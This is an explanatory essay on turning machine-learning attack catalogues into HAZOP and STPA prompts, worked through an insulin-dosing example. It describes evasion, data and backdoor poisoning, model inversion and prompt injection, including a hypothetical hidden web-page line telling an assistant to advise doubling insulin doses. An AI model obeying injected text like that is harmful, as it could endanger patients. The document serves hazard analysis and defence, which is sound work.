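# Deriving HAZOP and STPA Guidewords from Catalogues of Attacks on Machine Learning

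## HAZOP, STPA and the catalogues of attacks on machine learning

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering concerned with identifying how a system could harm someone, preferably before it is in use. Two of its established methods are HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). In both, a team of analysts works through a fixed set of prompts one at a time. The prompts in HAZOP are guidewords, which are short words or phrases such as "no", "more" or "late". Analysts apply each guideword to a property of some part of the system to suggest a particular kind of departure from what the designers intended. The prompts in STPA are questions about the commands that one part of the system gives another and the circumstances in which those commands would be dangerous.

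Chemical engineers devised the HAZOP guidewords for pipes, pumps and vessels. A system that contains machine learning can fail in ways they had no reason to consider. Attackers can cause some of these failures by tampering with the examples a model learns from, or by giving a trained model an input designed to mislead it. Security researchers collect such attacks in public catalogues, and some engineers have proposed turning the catalogue entries into prompts for HAZOP and STPA.

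### An insulin-dosing system

An insulin-dosing system helps show what each method does. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that generates attack scenarios for medical devices, describes a typical one. A glucose meter measures the patient's blood sugar, for instance every five minutes, and sends the reading to a phone app, which displays and stores it. The reading then goes over a network link to a machine-learning model in the cloud, which combines it with the patient's physiological characteristics to predict the dose of insulin the patient needs. The dose goes back to the app, which either passes it to an automatic pump or shows it to the patient, who injects the insulin by hand.

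Often no single company builds the whole system. According to Hallajiyan and colleagues, patients or clinics frequently assemble the parts after buying them, and one app may work with several brands of meter. Analysts who study the system at the design stage therefore have to reason about devices that their company did not make and may never have seen.

Hallajiyan and colleagues include only five elements (the meter, the app, the link, the model and the pump) because they study false data that reach a model already in use. Covering attacks on learning requires a sixth, the store of training data, which holds the past readings and doses from which the model learned. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) include such a store in their general picture of an AI system and assume that developers retrain the model from time to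 time on data collected during operation. In the insulin system, today's readings could then affect next month's doses.

### HAZOP

The British chemical company ICI laid the basis for HAZOP in 1963, and the first published guide followed in 1977. *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand's course material, describes the usual form of a study. A leader with no responsibility for the plant chairs a series of meetings, each at most two hours long. Engineers from several disciplines take part, and a secretary fills in a worksheet as they talk.

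The team first divides the system into nodes, which are the parts to be studied. A node might be a pump or a pipe in a plant, or the connection between the meter and the app in the insulin system. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, or what should happen there. At the connection, a correct reading for the right patient should reach the app every five minutes. The team then chooses an attribute, a property of the node that may depart from this intent. Haugen and Rausand call these process parameters, and their examples are mostly physical, such as flow, pressure and temperature. For a data connection, the attributes include the reading's value, its arrival time and the patient it belongs to.

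Next the leader applies a guideword to the attribute. The combination is a deviation, such as "no reading" or "late dose". If the deviation is credible, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow from it and which safeguards already exist. "No reading" could come from a flat battery, a phone left in another room or someone jamming the radio signal. The model might then predict a dose from an old reading. An alarm in the app after a missed reading would be a safeguard, as would an upper limit on what the pump delivers. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change and names the person responsible for it. If the team cannot decide, it records what information it lacks. It repeats these steps for each remaining guideword, then moves on to the next attribute and the next node.

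IEC 61882, the international application guide for HAZOP, lists seven basic guidewords and four more for time and sequence. The table gives their meanings, using a reading from the glucose meter as the example.

| Guideword | Meaning | Applied to a glucose reading |
|---|---|---|
| No (not) | Nothing of what the designers intended happens | No reading reaches the app |
| More | A quantity is higher than intended | The reading is above the patient's true level |
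| Less | A quantity is lower than intended | The reading is below the patient's true level |
| As well as | Something happens in addition to the intended activity | A stray second reading arrives with the right one |
| Part of | Only some of the intended activity happens | The value arrives without the time of measurement |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intended activity happens | A falling level appears as a rising one |
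| Other than | Something else takes the place of the intended activity | Another patient's reading arrives |
| Early, late | The timing differs from the intention | The reading arrives after the model has predicted the dose |
| Before, after | A step comes out of sequence | Two readings arrive in the wrong order |

Teams already adapt this list, so adding a guideword for attacks on machine learning would follow an old practice. Haugen and Rausand add "faster", "slower" and "where else", and they use some of the time words mainly for batch processes, where the order of steps matters. They apply only the relevant combinations of guideword and parameter, and for some parameters, such as maintenance or sampling, they may use no guideword.

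The guidewords describe a departure without specifying its cause, whereas an attack name may specify one. Haugen and Rausand list nine possible causes of "no flow", including a blockage, a burst pipe, a wrongly fitted valve and a section that someone closed off by mistake. The engineers in the room have to supply such causes from what they know of the plant, so the quality of a HAZOP depends heavily on who attends. A team with no security specialist could discuss "no reading" at length and consider batteries and radio range but never jamming.

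A HAZOP is also hard to time, because it is most useful early, while the design can still change, but needs a fairly complete design. Haugen and Rausand describe the usual compromise as a final check once the detailed design is ready.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA. She argued that accidents in complex systems often happen without any part breaking. Every component may meet its specification while the system as a whole loses control of something dangerous. STPA therefore analyses control, in four steps.

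In the first step, the analysts write down losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders cannot accept, such as a patient's death or injury. The analysts may also count the disclosure of medical records as a loss. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. One hazard for the insulin system is that the patient receives more insulin than their blood sugar level requires.

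The second step produces the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the actions they issue, the process they control and the feedback they receive. In the insulin system, the process is the patient's blood sugar. The cloud model is a controller because it sets the dose. Its control action is the dose command, which the pump carries out, and the meter supplies the feedback. A patient who injects by hand is also a controller, because they can refuse a dose that looks wrong.

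The third step goes through each control action and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that leads to a hazard in a certain context, and STPA recognises four types:

- The controller does not give the action: no dose, although the patient's blood sugar is high and still rising.
- The controller gives the action where it causes a hazard: a dose, although the blood sugar is already low.
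- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: a mealtime dose that arrives hours after the meal.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon: an infusion that continues after the blood sugar has returned to normal.

Each unsafe control action in STPA must include its context, because whether "the model orders five units" is safe depends on the state of the patient.

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could come about or how a sound action could go wrong in its execution. Suppose the model orders a full dose for a patient whose blood sugar is low. One scenario is that the reading it received was too high. The causes that contribute to a scenario are called causal factors, and here the causal factor is false feedback. The feedback could be false because a sensor was worn, two patients' phones were mixed up, or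 someone altered the reading on its way to the app. The third step is bounded because there are four types of unsafe control action and a finite number of control actions, but the fourth has no such limit, so analysts have to judge when they have thought of enough scenarios.

STPA-Sec, a security variant of STPA, keeps the link from losses to hazards to control actions. Hallajiyan and colleagues explain that it adds adversarial thinking to the search for causes, so analysts consider how someone could exploit a vulnerability to cause the hazardous state, as well as how that state could arise by accident.

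HAZOP and STPA can find the same fault by working in opposite directions. In HAZOP, analysts identify a reading that is too high as a deviation at the connection between the meter and the app, then trace its effects forward to the patient. In STPA, they start with the patient's injury and work back to the false reading. A prompt taken from an attack catalogue could therefore be used alongside "more" and "less" at the start of a HAZOP discussion, or as a suggested cause in the last step of STPA.

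### Three catalogues

An attack catalogue is a published list of known threats to machine learning, each with a name and a description. It is mainly for people who secure systems. Three catalogues are widely used, and their entries differ a good deal in form.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy numbered NIST AI 100-2. The current edition, approved on 20 March 2025, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It aims to provide a common language, which Vassilev and colleagues expect later standards and practice guides to draw on. According to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, it is intended for those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. An entry has a name, an identifier such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and a discussion based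 on the research literature. The taxonomy covers the life-cycle stage at which an attack occurs, what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and possible mitigations.

NIST sorts attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that this produces duplicates. Model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model itself, has three identifiers, and the entries for "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks under different objectives. In a workshop, these duplicates would waste time because the team would answer the same prompt twice.

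MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, and is meant for the same readers, the security staff who defend an organisation. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as gaining initial access to a system or stealing data from it. Techniques are the methods of achieving these goals, and are listed under the tactics. Each technique's entry gives its name, identifier and description, the kinds of system concerned, dates of creation and revision, and a maturity rating of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Many entries also refer to the corresponding ATT&CK entry.

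ATLAS changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with banks, security firms and other companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents (systems that act with little human supervision). MITRE now issues a release every month. Anyone who copies ATLAS entries into a prompt list will have to keep updating it, whereas the HAZOP guidewords "no", "more" and "less" have never needed updating.

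The third catalogue, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is much shorter. It lists the ten main security risks to applications that use large language models (LLMs). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list for web applications. The current edition of the LLM list appeared on 3 August 2026 and is meant for developers, software architects, security teams and their managers. It explains the risks, gives attack scenarios and mitigations, and maps the entries to NIST, ATLAS and other frameworks.

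SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten risks in order. The first seven are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on volume or cost), and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context that users are not meant to see, weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for retrieval), and improper handling of model output. Only some of these are attacks. "Misinformation" means that a model produces false but credible output, which can happen without an attacker. "Excessive agency" is a design weakness in which the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, so a mistaken or manipulated output can do damage. Such entries already resemble HAZOP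 deviations more closely than the names of attacks do.

A workshop leader who took the ranking as an order of likelihood would be reading too much into it. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) states that it tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents, but the two did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, first on the list, would not be in the top ten if the number of incidents alone decided. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident count alone cannot confirm it.

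Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams already use the OWASP list as a checklist when they model threats or stage trial attacks on their own systems. Using the list in a safety workshop is a small change in practice but a larger change in method, because a safety workshop is supposed to find accidental causes as well as deliberate ones.

### Four attacks

Four attacks recur in the proposals to derive prompts from catalogues.

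**Evasion** is an attack on a trained model. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input so that the model gives a wrong output, often in a way a person would not notice. In the insulin system, the altered input would be a series of glucose readings that look ordinary but lead to a wrong dose.

**Poisoning** takes place before or during training. MITRE defines *Poison Training Data* as an attack in which the attacker modifies training data or its labels, planting a weakness that takes effect later and may be hard to detect. In the insulin system, the attacker alters the stored training data, possibly months before any patient receives a wrong dose.

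**Model inversion** is an attack on privacy. The attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data, in this case the medical records of earlier patients.

Infosecurity Magazine defines **prompt injection** as input that alters a language model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and the input may come from an attacker or a legitimate user. According to the previous edition's entry, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the text need not be visible to a human reader as long as the model processes it. The insulin system as described has no language model, so the attack does not apply unless the designers add one, for example in an app assistant that answers the patient's questions.

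The three catalogues classify attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own list of attacks to the identifiers in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. The table counts the matches they found and adds each attack's place in the OWASP list reported by SC Media.

| Attack | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2 entries | 3 entries | No entry of that name |
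| Data poisoning | 5 entries | 5 entries | Fifth, together with model poisoning |
| Model inversion | 1 entry, "reconstruction" | 1 entry | No entry of that name |
| Prompt injection | 6 entries | 4 entries | First |

If analysts turned every entry into a prompt, a workshop using NIST's taxonomy would consider data poisoning five times. A workshop using the OWASP list would consider it once, and evasion would not come up by name. The number and subject of the prompts would depend on how the catalogue is arranged, and hardly at all on the system under study.

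Some entries also fit a workshop better than others. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who read journals and conference proceedings to prepare an attack, but this reading doesn't cause any part of the insulin system to malfunction. Model inversion can expose a patient's records without making any dose wrong. Poisoning does lead to wrong doses, but so do careless labelling and a faulty meter that fed the store for a year, and a team that hears only the word "poisoned" may not think of either. The questions are therefore which catalogue entries would make useful workshop prompts, how to word them, and whether they help a team find hazards it would otherwise have missed or mainly lead it to the attacks on the list.

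## When an attack name can serve as a guideword

A catalogue entry can serve as a HAZOP guideword only if it meets the HAZOP standard's definition of one. The 2016 edition of that standard, IEC 61882, defines a guideword as a word or phrase that "expresses and defines a specific type of deviation from a property's design intent", as quoted in Goromaru's *Issues and Problems of Guide-word for Security and Safety on Risk Management*. A guideword's role is to stimulate imaginative thinking.

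The definition allows new guidewords. The standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), presents its lists as examples and makes choosing guidewords a step in preparing a study. Goromaru, of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, also counts as guidewords some phrases that nobody calls by that name. The four types of unsafe control action in STPA-Sec qualify, because a phrase such as "stopped too soon" describes how an action departs from what the designers intended.

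"Evasion", "poisoning", "prompt injection" and "model inversion" name things an attacker does. Each name combines an actor, a technique, a point of entry and an effect, and only the effect is a deviation. The catalogues encourage this bundling because their purpose is to describe attackers. NIST (2025) sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals and knowledge. In ATLAS, fourteen of the sixteen tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is trying to".

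The table separates the parts for the insulin system. The actor is an attacker in every row.

| Attack | Technique | Point of entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small changes to the input, chosen to mislead the model | Readings on their way to the model | The model accepts the readings and orders a wrong dose |
| Poisoning | Adding or altering training records | The store of training data | The model learns the wrong doses for some readings |
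| Prompt injection | Text that the model will take as a command | Anything a language model reads | The model obeys text that it should only have used as information |
| Model inversion | Repeated queries | The model's ordinary interface | The attacker learns about earlier patients, and no dose changes |

HAZOP practitioners already know the mistake of naming a cause or a consequence where a deviation belongs. *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives the example of a maintenance step in which someone replaces a check valve, which lets fluid through in one direction only. The guideword "reverse" should lead to the deviation "valve installed backwards", but novices may suggest "improper maintenance", which is the cause. For a step in which someone replaces a gasket, they may suggest "leak", which is the consequence of fitting the wrong gasket.

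Like "improper maintenance", "poisoned" explains how something came to be wrong, in this case the training data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of recording a cause as a deviation. In its HAZOP of an autonomous underwater vehicle, one row lists "attacked" as the deviation and contaminated input data as the cause. A HAZOP team would normally record these the other way round, with contaminated data as the deviation and an attack as one possible cause. As written, the row leaves out accidental contamination.

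Still, "poisoned" comes closer to passing the test than the other three names. It describes data that someone has contaminated on purpose, and Primatech accepts "contamination" as a proper deviation. An "evaded reading" or an "inverted model" describes nothing that an engineer could look for in the system.

The definition can affect which remedy a team recommends. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), which adapts HAZOP to robots that work with people, states that the aim is to identify all the hazards and that the guideword which led to each one is of no real importance. One could argue from this that the definition matters little in practice, and "poisoned" is indeed useful if it makes a team notice that nobody checks the training data. But a team that records only "an attacker alters the data" may recommend better passwords for the data store, which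 would do nothing about careless labelling.

An attack prompt names the attack, such as "poisoned". The alternative is an effect prompt, which names only what goes wrong with an element, whatever the cause.

### Rewording the four entries

For evasion, the effect prompt is "reading accepted but misinterpreted". Suppose an attacker changes each reading in a series by a few per cent. Every value is plausible, so the app passes the series on, and the model orders twice the right dose. The standard guideword "more" would already have led the team to consider a reading above the patient's true level, but the team might well have dismissed an error of a few per cent as harmless. That judgement assumes that a small error in the reading produces a small error in the dose. Evasion exploits cases where this assumption fails. According to NIST, attackers can often change a model's classification with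 minimal changes to the input.

Sensor drift is an imperfect accidental counterpart to evasion. An ageing meter reads slightly higher each week, but the values still look ordinary and the model treats them as true. Here the model interprets a false value correctly, whereas in evasion the model itself makes the error. A closer match would be true but unusual readings from a patient whose illness nobody in the training data had. The effect prompt is broad enough to suggest all of these cases, but "evasion" would suggest only the attack.

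The effect prompt for poisoning, "learned from false data", needs a node that many diagrams omit. A diagram of the insulin system in operation would not show the training store. If the leader reads out "poisoned" at the link, the team will probably think of someone altering today's reading, which is a different attack and calls for different safeguards. The analysts have to draw the training store before either wording can help. Qi, Conmy and colleagues had the same problem. Their diagram of the whole vehicle had no natural place for how its model was trained, so they added a second level with nodes such as "data collection" and "labeling".

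Once the training store is on the diagram as a new node, the analysts may not need a new guideword. Primatech maintains that applying a standard guideword to a process parameter can generate any conceivable deviation. For instance, "as well as" applied to the composition of a liquid gives "contamination". Applied to the contents of the training store, it gives records that do not belong there, and "other than" applied to the recorded doses gives wrong labels.

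The claim is hard to test, because a determined leader can stretch "other than" to cover almost anything. Primatech also concedes that "as well as flow" has no meaning until someone asks what else could happen while the fluid is flowing. An effect prompt is that kind of rephrasing done in advance. Strictly speaking, "learned from false data" is therefore a ready-made deviation, because it already includes the attribute. It should be most useful to a team in which nobody has trained a model. But the team may read ready-made deviations off a list without thinking, and Primatech warns that analysts who choose deviations by rote will probably miss important ones.

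Mislabelled data is the accidental counterpart of poisoning. Clinic staff might enter the total daily dose where the form asks for the mealtime dose, so that the model learns to order too much. Qi, Conmy and colleagues have a row for labelling mistakes that make the model's predictions less accurate, but it belongs to a different node from their row for poisoning. With the effect prompt, the team could discuss mislabelling and poisoning together and ask who checks a record before the model learns from it.

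The effect prompt for prompt injection, "data treated as instruction", follows almost directly from NIST's definition. The attack works because untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The language model receives both as one text and may follow a sentence that it should only have used as information. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* adds that attackers often want the model to ignore part of its original instructions and follow theirs.

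The insulin system has no language model, so the team can remove the prompt from its list. MITRE labels ATLAS techniques with the platforms they apply to, such as "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI", which makes such decisions easier. If the designers later add an app assistant that looks up answers on health websites, the prompt applies again. In MITRE's *Indirect*, attackers place instructions in a separate source, such as a website or database, from which the model then takes text. An attacker could hide a line on a web page instructing the assistant to tell every user to double the evening dose.

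The accidental counterpart is stray instruction text. Suppose a nurse writes "disregard earlier doses and restart at ten units" in a patient's notes, as a message to a colleague. Months later the assistant reads the notes to answer a question and repeats the instruction as current advice. No one attacked the system, but the assistant made the same error as with the hidden line on the web page. The effect prompt covers both cases, and so does one obvious safeguard, which is to prevent the assistant from giving any dose that did not come from the dosing model.

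Unlike the other attacks, model inversion does not change the dose. The readings, the model and the pump continue to work as the designers intended. An STPA analysis can include the attack only if the analysts counted the disclosure of medical records as a loss in the first step.

In HAZOP, whether model inversion counts as a deviation depends on how the team has written the design intent. It doesn't count if the intended output is "a correct dose", but if the intent is "a correct dose and nothing about other patients", the guideword "as well as" would lead the team to it. The matching effect prompt would be "output discloses private data". The same kind of disclosure can happen by accident, for example when a developer leaves a diagnostic feature switched on and the app shows a patient the past records most similar to their own. Whoever commissions the study should decide beforehand whether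 it covers privacy, or the team may reopen the question at every node.

### One prompt for accidents and attacks

The catalogues do not list the accidental counterparts of attacks. NIST explicitly leaves out design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. Someone who knows the system has to write the accidental counterparts, which takes more work than copying a list of attacks.

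Even when the same prompt leads the team to both an accident and an attack, the team needs to treat them as separate causes. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) points out that an accident might trigger a particular failure once in a million times, while an attacker who controls the route to that failure might trigger it every time. Safety engineers can often estimate the frequency of accidents from past data. Past data are much less useful for predicting what attackers will do, because attackers change their methods, so security engineers tend to plan for the worst case.

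Accidental and deliberate causes also need different safeguards. The app could catch a loose sensor by rejecting sudden jumps between readings, but an attacker who knew about this check would change the readings gradually. A worksheet for effect prompts therefore needs separate lines for the accidental and deliberate causes of a deviation, each with its own likelihood estimate and safeguards. If a team combines them on one line as "bad data" and rates it as rare, it loses this distinction, which is the main information the catalogue could have provided.

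Security specialists also object that an effect prompt discards the detail that made the catalogue useful. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, for example, the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned records. A team given the prompt "learned from false data" might recommend a second check of every label and believe that it has dealt with the problem, although such a check could pass every poisoned record. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a certain pattern, so the model could perform well in an ordinary accuracy test that would have exposed a year of careless labelling. Neither variant has a close accidental counterpart, so a team thinking about honest mistakes is unlikely to think of them.

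The catalogue entry is best kept as an example under the prompt. The worksheet heading would be "learned from false data", and the examples beneath it would be mislabelled records, a faulty meter and data poisoning. The data poisoning example would include the clean-label and backdoor variants and give their NIST identifiers, so that a specialist could look up the details. Someone could update the examples with each new release of the catalogue while the heading stayed the same for years. Because examples can also draw a team's attention, the leader might hold them back until the team has suggested its own causes.

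This reply is convincing for poisoning and evasion, whose effects have many possible causes, but less convincing for model inversion, where nearly all the useful information is in the technique. A team without a specialist is unlikely to infer from "Output discloses private data" that someone could rebuild a medical record from a long series of dose predictions. The team would learn this mainly from the example, and the effect prompt would be little more than a heading for it.

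### Microsoft's review questions

Microsoft published an arrangement of this kind in November 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) starts from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and adds questions for security design reviews. One part sets out new considerations for reviewers, each with questions, example attacks and the names of related threats. The other contains the full threat entries, with descriptions, variants, mitigations, severity ratings and comparable attacks on ordinary software.

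Security engineers and data scientists seldom have the same skills, and Marshall and colleagues wanted them to be able to discuss the threats without learning each other's profession. Both groups read the questions, while the full entries are mainly for the data scientists who may have to build the defences. The guidance also includes training data stores and the systems that host them in the review, so it covers the node that would be missing from a diagram of the insulin system in operation.

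Some of the questions name an attack, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others describe only an effect. One is how the reviewers would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error report, and another is whether they could trace a sudden fall in the model's confidence to the data that caused it. A worn glucose meter could cause either effect, even though the guidance is about attacks.

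Many of the questions concern detection and recovery, such as whether the team can isolate the bad data and return to an earlier version of the model. A HAZOP team would discuss these under safeguards, after identifying the deviation. Marshall and colleagues take the deviation for granted by telling reviewers to assume that someone has compromised both the training data and its provider. With that assumption, a team studying the insulin system does not have to argue about whether anyone would attack a dosing model. But the assumption does not help the team work out which false records would lead to a dangerous dose, which a safety study must do.

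The guidance is also dated. Its questions refer to eleven threats, which do not include prompt injection, so a team with a language model in its system would have to write that question itself. Because the document is guidance and not an experiment, it shows that someone can rewrite catalogue entries as questions, but not whether the questions help reviewers find more.

### The number of cells

Every prompt added to a HAZOP list takes time, because in principle the team applies it to each attribute of each node. A cell is one combination of node, attribute and prompt. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real study. The insulin system with its training store has six nodes. Suppose the team considers three attributes at each node (value, timing and the patient concerned) and uses eight guidewords (the seven basic ones and "late"). That gives 6 × 3 × 8 = 144 cells.

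| Prompt list | Prompts | Cells | Two-hour meetings, at two minutes a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guidewords | 8 | 144 | 3 |
| With 12 attack prompts | 20 | 360 | 6 |
| With 4 effect prompts | 12 | 216 | 4 |

Twelve attack prompts would be a modest selection. Kiribuchi and colleagues' matches link the four attacks alone to 13 entries in ATLAS and 14 in NIST's taxonomy. Turning each entry into a prompt would make the study more than two and a half times as long.

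These totals exaggerate the difference, because many of the cells make no sense. For example, neither "learned from false data" nor "poisoned" applies to the pump. If the leader used each added prompt at only one suitable node, 12 attack prompts would bring the total to 180 cells and four effect prompts would bring it to 156. At two minutes a cell, they differ by 48 minutes. A leader who prepares carefully could get through either list, so the accidental causes that effect prompts bring up are a much stronger reason to use them than the time they save.

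Published figures also show that few cells may merit interpretation. Guiochet reports on three robot projects in which an analyst applied guidewords to models of human-robot interaction. One task, in which a robot helps a patient stand up, had nine conditions and six guidewords, which gave 54 possible deviations. In a project on an industrial robot, the analyst considered 2,196 deviations in the messages between people and machine. Only 87 merited an interpretation, and 36 led to a recommendation. In another project, the analyst interpreted 589 of 1,397 deviations, so the share varies widely between projects.

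Each of these studies took one person less than half a month. For the industrial robot, which had 324 further deviations in another part of the analysis, this is at most about two minutes per deviation, assuming a working month of 160 hours. The comparison with a workshop is rough because Guiochet's analysts did most of the work alone and took the results to experts afterwards, whereas in a conventional HAZOP every minute spent dismissing a meaningless cell takes up everyone's time.

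Adding cells does not necessarily make a study more complete. Goromaru warns that teams that insist on covering everything can spend too long filling in every cell. They may also write one entry in a cell, feel satisfied and stop thinking. That single entry is likely to be the attack if the prompt names one. If the prompt names an effect instead, the entry could be an attack or an accident, and the leader still has to ask for the other kind of cause.

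## Attack terms as HAZOP guidewords, from early security studies to machine learning

By 2001, security engineers were writing their own HAZOP guidewords for ordinary computer systems. Because the standard guidewords do not refer to intruders, some engineers borrowed words from lists of attacks, while others reinterpreted the standard ones. Both approaches later reappeared in work on machine learning.

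### A sentence with four slots

In *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs*, Winther, Johnsen and Gran (2001) argued that developers of safety-critical systems often paid too little attention to security, possibly because few security methods fitted in with safety work. They adapted HAZOP mainly by giving it new guidewords and attributes. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, they thought a team could deal with security as part of its ordinary hazard analysis.

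The analyst builds a sentence from four parts. The table gives the examples that Goromaru lists for each.

| Part of the sentence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Intent word | Deliberate, unintentional |
| Attribute | Disclosure, manipulation, stoppage, corruption |
| Component | Firewall, service |
| Cause word | Insider, technical failure, virus, breakage |

One example of the filled-in template is "deliberate manipulation of the firewall by an insider". In the insulin system, "deliberate manipulation of the training store by an insider" describes a poisoning attack. If the analyst changes the first word to "unintentional", it describes clinic staff entering the wrong dose by mistake. The template therefore leads a team to the accidental counterpart of an attack, provided the team tries both intent words each time.

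An attribute in HAZOP is normally a neutral property, but in this template it is already a deviation, and the guidewords specify who or what caused it and whether it was deliberate. This gives the team causes it would otherwise have to think of itself. That helps a team without a security specialist, but only with the causes on the list, and "manipulation by an insider" doesn't explain how the insider might do it.

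The examples in the table produce 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 sentences for each component. The insulin system has six elements, which makes 192 sentences, compared with 144 cells for the standard guidewords. Some of the sentences are meaningless because a technical failure cannot be deliberate. In *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis that reviews methods for combining the two disciplines, Johnson (2020) reports that Winther and colleagues expected the work to become tedious with many components unless the team used knowledge of the actual threats.

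### The standard words with new meanings

Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004), in *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, objected that these guidewords were too restricted to draw on the analysts' creativity. They kept the standard HAZOP words and worked out what each could mean in a use case, a short description of how someone uses a system to do a task. A use case has an actor, usually a person, and an association that connects the actor to the task. It also lists the conditions before and after the task and the steps in between.

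| What the analyst varies | Guidewords | Example of a new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's intent or action | No, more, less, as well as, other than | More: the actor repeats an action many times, or uses extreme values |
| The actor's capability | No, more, less, part of, as well as | More: the actor can achieve more than the designers intended |
| The association | No, more, less, as well as, reverse, other than | As well as: other actors can reach the same task |
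| Conditions before and after | No, as well as, part of, other than | Part of: the system makes only some of the required checks |
| A single step | No, more, less, other than | More: the program does something extra, as a Trojan horse does |
| The sequence of steps | Less, as well as, reverse, early, late, before, after, other than | Less: a step is missing |

None of these words names an attack, but some of their meanings come close to attacks on machine learning. In the insulin system, the app is an actor that asks the model for a dose. Applying "more" to this action gives an app that asks thousands of times in a row, which is how an attacker would carry out model inversion. "Other than" suggests an actor who uses the system for an unintended purpose, such as submitting readings that belong to no patient. The guidewords bring up these behaviours, but a specialist would still have to explain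 why they matter, for example that someone could learn about earlier patients from the model's answers.

The three researchers tried the method on a web shop with four use cases: browsing the catalogue, registering, ordering goods and changing a password. They derived requirements such as an automatic log-out for customers who walk away from the screen, a password policy and a secure record of transactions. They also found omissions in the use cases. None mentions cleaners, who may have physical access to the terminals and servers. A phrase such as "the system presents to the customer" leaves out that data travel over a network, where someone could intercept them. Similarly, diagrams tend to omit the training store because the people who draw them are describing the system's normal use.

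Srivatanakul and colleagues found the work repetitive and slow. They could not skip entries that looked like repeats, because these might be subtle variations of earlier ones. They also report that the three of them covered more together than one of them had alone in a first attempt. This lends some support to HAZOP's requirement for a team, although the group could also draw on the earlier attempt.

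They considered checklists of known problems too rigid to uncover new threats, but advised analysts not to ignore their contents. They added reminders about timing, confusing interfaces and the way a system presents data, and asked analysts to consider at least confidentiality, integrity and availability for every use case. In practice, their method combines general guidewords with a short checklist.

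### Verbs from an incident taxonomy

In 2015, Wei, Matsubara and Takada came closer to the present proposals by taking guidewords for embedded systems from an existing catalogue. Goromaru traces the terms to *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, which Howard and Longstaff wrote at Sandia National Laboratories in 1998. According to Johnson, the primary guidewords "probe", "scan" and "read" describe ways of getting information. The secondary guidewords are "flood", "authenticate", "spoof", "modify" and "bypass".

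Several of these verbs work well as guidewords for the link between the glucose meter and the model. "Flood" suggests traffic that keeps the readings from arriving, "modify" suggests an altered reading, and "spoof" suggests a device posing as the meter. The standard words "no", "more" and "other than" lead to the same deviations, so the verbs mainly add a method of attack. "Probe" and "scan" are less useful in a safety workshop because neither changes a dose. "Authenticate" presumably refers to logging in under a false identity, but it would puzzle most teams because honest users authenticate themselves every day.

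The verbs come from attacks on computer networks, and they cover machine learning unevenly. An analyst who applies "modify" to the training store will find poisoning, and one who applies it to the readings will find false readings, but the word gives no indication that a change of a few per cent could double the dose. An analyst who did not already know about evasion would probably look for large changes.

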